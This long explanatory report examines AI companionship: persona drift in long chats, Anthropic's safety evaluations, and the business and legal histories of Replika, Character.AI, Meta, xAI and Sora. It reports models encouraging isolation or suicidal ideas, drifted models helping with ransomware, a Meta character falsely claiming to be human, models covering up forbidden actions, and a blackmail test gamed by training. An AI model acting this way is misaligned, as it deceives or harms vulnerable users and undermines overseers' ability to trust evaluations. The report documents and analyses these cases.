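In one conversation, Qwen promised a simulated user who was isolating himself that it would be with him forever, and didn't encourage him to talk to anyone else. In another, Llama missed signs that a user was suicidal and encouraged the idea. Nobody had tried to trick either model into misbehaving. OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and this kind of drift could be one reason, though these experiments didn't include ChatGPT.

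"Drift" may suggest a slower process than the researchers measured. A model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. Practical questions brought it back. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker of illegal financial information, and it began to refuse some harmful requests again after a series of ordinary questions about investing. A lonely person who keeps writing about loneliness doesn't ask the kind of practical questions that bring the model back.

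Lu and colleagues also linked drift from the assistant persona to more severe misuse. They assigned a model a role, had it answer an unrelated question, and then asked for something harmful, such as tactics for a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Models that had stayed close to the persona hardly ever complied. But the researchers caused the drift with role-play instructions, and they didn't directly test whether an hour of talk about grief would also make a model more willing to help with ransomware.

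They did find a partial remedy that works for both problems. The researchers set a minimum, τ, for how assistant-like the activations must be, and correct them whenever they fall below it. If h is the list of activations and v the assistant direction, they replace h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along v. Suppose v has length 1, the minimum is 5 and the model has slipped to 2. Then ⟨h, v⟩ − τ is −3, and the formula adds 3v, which brings the model back to 5. At a position of 6 the formula changes nothing. The British researchers' steering vector, by contrast, pushed the model by the same amount all the time.

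This correction cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the model's character, without lowering its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the emotional conversations with the correction applied, Qwen still offered support but encouraged the user to seek out other people.

The models in these experiments were far less capable than the best available, and the vulnerable users were simulated. Real people might change the subject more or less often. Drift also occurs outside emotional conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 moved away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

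### Safety tests and the division of effort

AI developers now routinely test how models treat vulnerable users before releasing them. When OpenAI published its estimates of emotional attachment in October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes users' wellbeing among the company's standard safety evaluations. Across those evaluations as a whole, Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results on mental health and child safety comparable to those of Opus 5.

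"Comparable" means that the new model is no worse than the old one, but it doesn't show how often either fails. Mental health tests are also an imperfect guide to emotional reliance, because a model could respond well to every mention of suicide and still encourage someone to spend each evening talking to it.

The same system cards also cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, so tests of wellbeing have not replaced those subjects. This is evidence against the crudest version of the displacement claim, in which companies give up work on catastrophic risks to look after lonely users. It does not show how much effort goes into each.

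That effort is difficult to divide because the same team at Anthropic studies the risks of AI models and develops Claude's persona, according to the company's *Alignment* team page. A researcher there who works on how Claude gives advice might count toward either. Figures for staff and computing power by project would help, but someone would still have to decide how to classify an experiment like the one on ethical dilemmas, which used advice to prevent blackmail.

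The company's interpretability team has also changed its priorities, for reasons unrelated to companionship. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has shifted from basic science, a long-term effort to understand neural networks, toward research that can help with safety within 18 months. His reasons include attacks by AI systems on real computer systems, attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions, and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down.

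Automation may also reduce the competition for staff. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models. For all ten, it found fixes that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable. If automation can fix faults like sycophancy with so little staff time, a company has less need to choose between fixing them and working on severe risks. But in the blackmail experiments, training on scenes like the test improved the test score far more than it improved the model. People would therefore still have to find out which of Claude's fixes work in real conversations, and that takes the time of the same researchers who investigate deception and sabotage.

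## Character.AI and Replika: companies built on companionship

Companionship is a small share of what people do with ChatGPT and Claude, so OpenAI and Anthropic can discourage it without losing most of their customers. Replika and Character.AI built their whole businesses on artificial characters. Character.AI's users averaged two hours a day on the service, but the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its court filings suggest that people will pay very little for such characters, even when they spend a lot of time with them.

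### Replika and an early dispute at OpenAI

Replika lets people create an artificial friend. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had built a chatbot from a dead friend's text messages. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, Replika was using a language model that OpenAI offered to developers through its API. Use boomed during the pandemic. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexually charged exchanges were common. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings.

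Gretchen Krueger, one of the OpenAI safety and policy researchers who took a closer look, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI's staff had argued about emotional dependence some four years before the flattering GPT-4o update. Restraint was probably easier for the company in 2021, when it had no consumer chatbot of its own to protect.

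Replika continued operating with other models. In February 2023 it removed erotic chat, and many users who thought of their companions as partners grieved. In March it restored the feature for people who had signed up before February. OpenAI made a similar concession in 2025, when it brought GPT-4o back only for paying users.

In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka, Replika's developer, €5 million after finding that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing the data and no working age checks.

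### From general AI to entertainment

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a family of conversational models. According to Contrary Research, they grew frustrated with Google's reluctance to release it, and in November 2021 they founded the company that became Character.AI. Shazeer wanted to get the technology "out there to billions of users". The company later described its founders' goal as "personalized superintelligence", which is much more ambitious than building a companion app.

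The service became popular because of a tool that let anyone create a character and publish it for others to talk to. Victor and Clark, in *Character.AI in Talks to Raise Funding as Meta Platforms Tests Rival*, mention chatbots modelled on the television gangster Tony Soprano and on Elon Musk. By October 2026 the company was describing itself to the bankruptcy court as an AI "entertainment platform". This is good evidence that demand can change a developer's direction, though the founders had chosen to offer characters from the start. The filings don't break down users' time into companionship and entertainment.

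Investors put $150 million into Character.AI in 2023, at a valuation of $1 billion. Victor and Clark reported that the company was in talks to raise more four months later. It had 30 employees, and demand for its chatbots was rising fast.

In August 2024 Google hired back both founders and some of their researchers, and licensed Character.AI's technology. Press reports put the price at about $2.7 billion, so early investors did well. But Google was paying for researchers and models, and did not acquire the companion business. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* notes that such deals have often left the remaining startup struggling. Character.AI stopped developing its own models.

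### Revenue per user

Colin Adams, who was chief executive by the time of the bankruptcy, described the company's finances in a sworn declaration on 13 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports its main figures. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Its revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, of which $2.8 million came from subscriptions and about $2.5 million from advertising. Revenue per user that month was therefore

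$5.3 million ÷ 12 million users = $0.44.

Two hours a day comes to 62 hours in August, so the company earned about 0.7 cents per hour of use. The true figure could be higher, because the two-hour average may apply only to days when people opened the app. If they opened it one day in five, the company earned about 3.6 cents an hour.

Costs were higher than that. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the declaration. Between January and August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on salaries and benefits.

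| | Per month | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, August 2026 | $5.3 million | $0.44 |
| Computing, average for January to August 2026 | $7.0 million | $0.58 |
| Salaries and benefits, average for January to August 2026 | $2.5 million | $0.21 |

Computing alone cost more than users brought in. The main uncertainty is the number of users, because the declaration doesn't give a date for the 12 million figure. A different number would change the last column, but there would still be a shortfall in the totals.

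Revenue per user had been rising fast. PYMNTS reported annualised revenue of about $30 million in mid-2025 and 20 million monthly users that February, which works out to roughly 12.5 cents per user a month. A year later, revenue per user was about three and a half times as high, mostly because the company had begun showing advertisements and had far fewer users.

Few Character.AI users subscribed. At its 2025 price of $9.99 a month, subscription revenue of $2.8 million implies about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of monthly users. Replika had a smaller audience, but a larger share of it paid. Reuters reported in March 2023 that 250,000 of its 2 million users were subscribers. In *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, the market research firm Sacra attributes the difference to pricing. Replika asks for money early, which deters many people but makes each customer worth more, whereas Character.AI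 let anyone chat for free and hoped that the heaviest users would upgrade.

The market for companion apps is small relative to the attention it gets. The app research firm Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that these apps would take in about $120 million worldwide that year. It counted 220 million downloads up to that July and found that the top 10% of the apps earned 89% of the revenue. App-store estimates leave out advertising and web subscriptions, so the full market is larger. Even so, ChatGPT's annualized revenue from advertising alone is about eight times Appfigures' estimate.

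### The lawsuits and the end of open-ended chat for minors

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had grown attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Other families later sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

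Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18 in October 2025 and eventually removed it. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company as calling these steps "more conservative than our peers". Although the company depended on engagement, it stopped offering its main product to minors. But it acted under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, so this is weak evidence of voluntary restraint.

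In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month. The state Attorney General's *Complaint* also names Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants, although both had left for Google. Some states have since passed laws on companion chatbots.

### Why Character.AI failed

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In court, it said that high costs, and potential liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, had left it unable to generate enough cash. Adams wrote that it had struggled with profitability "at all times". He is also a senior managing director at Areté Partners, the company's proposed financial adviser, and he wrote the declaration to support the company's requests to the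 court, including the rules for the sale. He therefore had a reason to present a sale as unavoidable, but the figures in his declaration are sworn and detailed.

Long chats were Character.AI's largest expense, and its most devoted users were the most expensive to serve. Computing costs fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and $7 million in 2026, as the company moved to cheaper chips and adapted models that other developers had published. Subscriptions brought in only about $0.6 million in January 2024. The gap between computing costs and revenue shrank from roughly $13 million a month to less than $2 million.

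Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, argues that the filings prove the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. That was true in August 2026, but the company was getting closer to covering its computing costs. Koebler also argues that the cost cuts made the product worse. If so, they may have driven users away.

**Low willingness to pay** was also part of the problem. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. To cover that from subscriptions alone, it would have needed about 1.1 million subscribers, four times as many as it probably had, and even more if new subscribers chatted more. Raising prices instead would have required an equally steep increase. People may value a companion highly but not pay for it because a free version is available or because they are teenagers without a bank card.

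Legal liability alone can't account for the losses. Monthly revenue of $5.3 million and a monthly loss of $8 million to $9 million imply total costs of $13 million to $14 million. Computing and staff took about $9.5 million, which leaves $4 million to $5 million for everything else, including marketing and lawyers. Even if all of that had gone to legal costs, the company would still have lost about $4 million a month without them.

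The indirect effect was probably greater. A company that loses money survives as long as investors keep funding it, as they have funded much larger AI developers. Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away from Character.AI, so liability may have determined when the company failed, though its costs were the underlying reason.

Character.AI also lost users because it banned minors from chat, but it is hard to tell how many. Its monthly audience fell 40%, from 20 million in February 2025 to about 12 million. Only about a tenth of its US accounts belonged to people registered as minors. The ban could explain most of the drop only if many teenagers had registered as adults or if minors used the service much more regularly than adults.

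Competition is the cause with the least direct evidence. Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* argues that Google, Meta and OpenAI can offer character chat at a loss because it keeps people using their other products, while Character.AI had to pay for computing from a much smaller income. Competition could explain the loss of users, but so could a worse product or stricter age checks. The argument does explain why companionship could remain attractive to Meta or xAI after a specialist company has failed at it.

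The most likely explanation is that Character.AI, despite an audience most consumer apps would want, never earned enough from its chats to pay for the servers that ran them, and that its legal troubles cut off the outside money that had been covering the difference. Heavy use is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the market pulls developers toward companions.

### The sale, and what became of users' chats

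Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models at a bankruptcy auction on 1 December 2026 with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney, which had ordered Character.AI in 2025 to stop using its characters without permission, agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Smirks and Pangs belongs to a venture fund managed by the New York firm Octave Advisors, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

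The winning bid was about 3% of the 2023 valuation and equal to six months of revenue at the August rate. Bankrupt companies sell in a hurry, so the price may understate what the service could earn. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the bid at $24.7 million. Disney's $20 million brings the total to $44.7 million, which is less than the debts of more than $50 million reported in Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

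The buyer also gets adult users' conversations. When it filed for bankruptcy, Character.AI told users that its privacy policy still protected their information and that they could delete their accounts or export their data. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called that policy "ambiguous" and quoted a Character.AI chatbot that had described itself to a user as "a safe, confidential space". A chatbot could thus have assured users who asked that their secrets were safe, though the company had not promised this.

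Smirks and Pangs had signed a contract in November, when its offer was $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that the contract required a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent. Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about users' privacy would lapse once the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for afterwards. The buyer would also not be liable for earlier conversations. The court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) likewise describes a sale "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows.

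On 23 November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. It covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The records include conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, some of them with characters posing as therapists. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged that user. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), citing North Carolina's attorney general, reports that the court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

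After the auction, Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and histories, and that no accounts of under-18s would transfer. Users attached to a character would lose it if the company erased the records, but the company could have asked each user to choose between transfer and deletion. The company can also exclude only the minors it can identify, so the account of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult could still transfer. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

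## Meta and xAI: companions inside general products

Meta and xAI don't depend on income from their AI characters, as Character.AI did to pay for its servers. Meta has advertising income from Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has belonged to his rocket company SpaceX since early 2026. Both deliberately added artificial characters and entertainment to products that people already used for other things. In 2026, however, both also launched agents, programs that carry out errands such as booking travel, which would be surprising if their products were simply drifting toward companionship.

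### What a private conversation is worth to an advertiser

A user who pays nothing still brings in money for a company that sells advertising. Roughly,

revenue per user = hours of use × ads per hour × price per ad.

A character can increase both the time people spend in an app and the price of the ads they see there. Someone who likes talking to the character may open the app more often and see more ads elsewhere in it. What they tell the character also helps the company predict what they will buy. Advertisers pay more for an ad that is likely to lead to a sale, so the price can rise even if the conversation itself contains no ads.

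Meta took in $64.60 billion between July and September 2026, almost all of it from advertising, and 3.64 billion people used its apps each day, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). That is $5.92 a month per daily user. If talking to a character made the ads a person sees 10% more valuable, Meta would gain 59 cents a month from that person, about as much as Character.AI spent on computing per user. The 10% is an invented figure, and outsiders can't check the real effect. But an effect that large would let Meta afford characters that lose money on their own, as Sacra argued.

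Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose which posts and ads they see. Its example was a user who chats about hiking and then sees ads for hiking boots. The policy did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea, and people elsewhere could avoid it only by not using the AI. Meta said it would not target ads using conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. The list did not include break-ups or money worries, which people often discuss with chatbots.

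### Zuckerberg's argument about friends

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, instead justified building companions as a way to help people who feel more alone than they would like. In April 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. He didn't expect AI to replace friendship in person, but he thought the stigma around AI companions would fade. By the time of the interview, people could already talk to artificial characters on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, some made by Meta and others by users with a tool called AI Studio.

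His first figure is probably too low. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 38% of American adults said they had five or more close friends and 8% said they had none, which makes an average below three unlikely. Many people do want more friends, but critics replied that this doesn't mean they want artificial ones. Meghana Dhar, a former Instagram executive, compared Meta to an arsonist who comes back as the fireman.

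The Canadian experiment on loneliness also counts against Zuckerberg's argument, because students who texted a stranger became less lonely, while those who texted a chatbot did not. Meta could introduce lonely people to each other more easily than almost any other company. His argument is stronger for people who are housebound or awake at three in the morning, because they may have no one else to talk to.

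### Meta's content rules

In August 2025 Reuters disclosed Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The rules also allowed false medical claims. A chatbot could, for example, say that doctors treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because no policy required its information to be accurate. The rules covered Meta's general assistant as well as its characters, so they also governed answers to people with real illnesses.

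Reuters also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose mind had never fully recovered from a stroke. He had been messaging Big sis Billie, a flirtatious AI character created by Meta. Billie told him she was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and died in March 2025.

Meta's subsequent restrictions applied only to teenagers and would not have protected Wongbandue. That August it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers and to avoid inappropriate romantic talk with them. In October it announced controls for parents, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its characters while it worked on a new version. Meta acted after 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety, and it announced the suspension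 days before a child-safety trial in New Mexico. It kept the characters available to adults, about whom officials were less worried.

Competition may explain why the rules were so loose. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Zuckerberg had pushed staff to relax the limits on chatbots because he felt Meta had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards.

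In September 2025 Meta also launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos. Meta can spread the cost of a generated video over millions of viewers and place ads between videos, whereas each chatbot reply serves one person. Zuckerberg told investors in October that people were returning to Vibes and that its use was growing quickly each week, but growth from an unknown starting point is weak evidence of demand. OpenAI launched a rival video app, Sora, five days after Vibes and later gave it up.

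### How Grok's companions reward continued talk

xAI released its first companions in July 2025. Ani is a flirtatious anime woman and Rudi is a red panda who tells bedtime stories or, in another mode, insults people. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* described them as a feature for paying subscribers, although the reviewer who wrote Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* found them free on an iPhone.

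Ani has an affection score. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, users raise it by chatting, giving compliments and spending time with the character, whose replies then become more emotional. Ani may also blush or send a heart, and has a sexual mode with lingerie, as Euronews (2025) reported. One Japanese user complained that ordinary conversation did not raise the score and only courtship did. The system works like levels in a video game, so a person who stops talking gives up progress toward the next reward.

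xAI also wrote the desire for attention into the characters' instructions. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation from early 2026, quotes a system prompt that told Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Another companion's prompt suggested throwing in a question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled. 404 Media found prompts exposed on Grok's website too, including those for a doctor and a therapist.

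The British study's survey of 100 models showed that chatbots were becoming friendlier but couldn't show whether developers intended this. At xAI, developers clearly did intend it. Two people told the *Post* that Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which records how long people talk to Grok. Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that Musk personally supervised Ani's creation and that xAI required female employees to provide their faces and voices for training.

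Advertising explains xAI's companions less well than it explains Meta's characters. xAI sold its companions mainly through subscriptions, which give a company little reason to prolong conversations. But growth in use can attract investors. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the *Post* that AI companies were trying to show they had growing user bases and something people might pay for.

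### Sexualised images and record engagement

In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image editor into X, Musk's social network, and users began asking it to undress real women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Many of the people harmed had never used Grok, so even a perfect measure of users' wellbeing would not have included the harm to them.

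On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). Critics said xAI was merely charging for the abuse. X later promised to block such pictures of real people where they are illegal, but *Post* reporters found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app. California, Britain and the European Commission opened investigations. Common Sense Media (2026) rated Grok unsafe for teenagers, partly because it was poor at identifying users under 18.

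The scandal initially made Grok more popular. Daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same period in December, and X's head of product announced record engagement on the network. But X's advertising sales fell by $100 million that quarter, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (2026). SpaceX blamed an overhaul of its advertising tools, which may be right. Many brands also avoid appearing beside pornography, so more engagement doesn't necessarily bring in more advertising money.

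xAI also provides some evidence about safety priorities. Two people told the *Post* that for most of 2025 only two or three employees worked on preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, while rivals had dozens. During the same period xAI was training Grok on sexually explicit conversations. The company evidently gave sexual content more attention than it gave severe risks. But there is no sign that it took people off safety work to do so, because the team was tiny anyway. After the scandal xAI tried to hire more safety staff, and one of the advertised jobs covered abuse, spam and child safety.

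### What Grok's users want and what they pay

Grok is the strongest evidence that sexual and entertainment use can dominate a general-purpose assistant. Gruber (2026) quotes a report in *The Information* in which two recent xAI employees estimated that pornographic images and videos, adult role-play and similar activity made up well over half of Grok's traffic. Herald Business adds that even Grok's coding model received many such requests, apparently because it was cheaper. These figures are employees' estimates, and "traffic" may give videos more weight than text, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's shares of messages. They also don't separate people who want a relationship with a character from people who want pornography.

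A majority on Grok can still be a small minority of all AI users, because people who want explicit material go where developers allow it. If 5% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users wanted it, that would be 60 million people. Grok had only about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Chowdhry's *SpaceX*. That number includes occasional users, since SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, counts people with an account as monthly users if they use a product once in 30 days.

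*WIRED* reports that Grok has 1.9 million subscribers, or 1.6% of its monthly users, which is below the 2.3% estimated for Character.AI. At $30 a month each, they would bring in $57 million a month. xAI's operating loss in 2025 averaged $533 million a month, based on the annual figure in *Social Media Today*. Most of that loss probably came from building and training models, so it doesn't show that the companions lost money, but the companions can't be sustaining the company.

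Grok's popularity didn't last either. Downloads fell from an estimated 20 million or more in January 2026 to 8.3 million in April, according to IBTimes UK's *'OpenAI Is Coke, Grok Is RC Cola'*. SpaceX then had to warn prospective investors about the features that had drawn attention. In its prospectus, the company said that Grok's explicit modes carry "heightened risks" and that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* (2026).

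xAI seems to have kept the companions all the same. *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update*, an anonymous blog and a weak source, describes new characters and an Android version.

### Developers that refuse

Other developers publicly rejected this business. In October 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI, said of erotic chatbots, "That's just not a service we're going to provide." He had argued that summer that developers shouldn't build AI that seems conscious. The refusal didn't cover every companion-like feature, and the same week Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an animated face called Mico. Refusing also cost Microsoft little, because it earns most of its money from businesses. Anthropic, which trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play, is in a similar position.

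### Muse and Grok Bot: agents for errands

Meta's newest consumer product, Muse, carries out tasks for its users. Meta launched it for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026, and it sends emails, books travel, fills in forms and makes long-term plans, according to Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, adds that it negotiates and pays on the user's behalf. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. That is a fast start, but the total equals only 0.3% of the number of people who use Meta's apps each day, and some accounts may be idle.

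Muse has a free version, subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and no ads. Zuckerberg expects it to earn more per user than Meta's apps, according to Bell's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026). The apps earn $5.92 per user a month, so about three in ten Muse users would need to pay for the $20 subscription to match that from subscriptions alone. The real target is higher because Meta earns several times the world average from each North American user. Zuckerberg must therefore expect an unusually high proportion of users to subscribe, or some other income, such as a percentage of the purchases Muse makes.

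Meta has less incentive to keep people talking to an agent. A paying user who asks Muse to book a flight wants it done quickly, and Meta gains nothing if the booking takes an hour. But personal information is at least as valuable to Meta as before, because Muse can read a user's email and remembers their preferences. Meta says it keeps these conversations out of its advertising systems, unlike conversations with Meta AI. It also plans a version of Muse that Meta itself can't look into. Until then, Constantin points out, the promise is only a policy that Meta could change.

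xAI has moved the same way. Its Grok Bot, released in August 2026, also works without waiting for a prompt. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) shows bots drafting introductions, collecting receipts and looking for flats. Hall (2026), writing for the Apple news site 9to5Mac, took the launch as part of an effort to repair Grok's reputation. In October Musk said that Grok Bot would also use Claude, according to Constantin's *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (2026), so the company behind Ani now relies partly on a model whose developer discourages romance.

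These launches are evidence against a simple drift toward companionship and entertainment. Meta and xAI had already built companions and could have built more, but their newest consumer products run errands. The reason may be that agents are now good enough to sell, or that companions had become a legal liability. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 48 states over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health, which probably made companions look like a riskier business.

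Agents could still become companions for some people. Muse and Grok Bot remember their users and start conversations on their own, and the bots in SpaceXAI's examples have names such as Kenny and Jenny. In an essay published a month before Muse's launch, Zuckerberg promised an agent that "understands you" and works to improve your relationships as well as your finances. Someone who asks it every evening how to get on with a difficult husband is using it for both practical help and emotional support, and Meta's count of accounts doesn't measure how often that happens.

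## Sora and the adult mode: products OpenAI gave up

Meta and xAI added agents in 2026 but kept their companions. OpenAI went further and gave up consumer products it had launched or promised. In the last week of March 2026, it announced the end of Sora, its app for AI-made video, and shelved a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The two decisions had different causes, but they are the strongest evidence against the drift. OpenAI has the largest consumer audience of any AI developer, so it should have been among the last to give up such products if demand for entertainment and companionship determined the industry's direction.

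### Sora's six months

OpenAI released the Sora app in September 2025, days after Meta launched its own feed of AI-made video. People used Sora to make short clips, often with themselves in them, and to watch other people's. OpenAI hoped it would grow into a social network. The app topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, but by January downloads had fallen by 45%.

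Sora grew to about a million users and then fell to around 500,000, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. Kotaku specifies that these were daily users. Other estimates are higher because they cover longer periods. Luminate's *Sayonara, Sora! Say Hello to Hollywood’s Uncertain Future Licensing to AI Giants* cites 5 million monthly users in March 2026, and Fast Company Middle East cites slightly more than a million weekly users earlier in the year. These two estimates are hard to reconcile, since together they would mean that hardly anyone came back from one week to the next. By either estimate, Sora was far smaller than ChatGPT, which had about 900 million weekly users.

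A person familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that Sora was losing roughly a million dollars a day. That is about $2 a day for each of its 500,000 daily users, or about $6 a month for each of its 5 million monthly users, which is ten times what Character.AI spent on computing per user. When Sora launched, the writer Cal Newport pointed out in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that TikTok is so much cheaper to run that it can stay free and pay the people who make its videos.

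Sora's closure also ended a partnership with Disney, which had agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years and to invest $1 billion in the company. No money had changed hands. The deal included stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares, but no cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). OpenAI therefore mainly lost an investor rather than a paying customer. Still, $1 billion would have covered Sora's losses for about 1,000 days, nearly the whole term of the licence.

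OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026 and shut the app on 26 April. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, it set 24 September as the last day for developers to use Sora through the API. It also dropped its plans for video inside ChatGPT.

### Scarce chips and "side quests"

OpenAI had begun to change direction months earlier. In December 2025, a week after the "code red" during which the company paused work on Sora, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the alert would force it to focus. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI faced growing competition on model quality and for business customers. By March 2026, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that launching so many products at once had left the company vulnerable, according to The Decoder (2026).

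Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff that month, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." She added that the company had to get productivity right, especially for businesses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* cites a *Journal* report of 16 March for her remarks. *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (Arámburo, 2026) reports that Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were deciding what else to cut. OpenAI announced the end of Sora eight days after the *Journal* report.

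OpenAI, like the other leading developers, didn't have enough chips, and this shortage explains its decision to give up Sora better than the losses alone do. Sora was losing a million dollars a day, or $365 million a year. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI was raising more than $120 billion at the time, so a year of losses equaled about 0.3% of that total.

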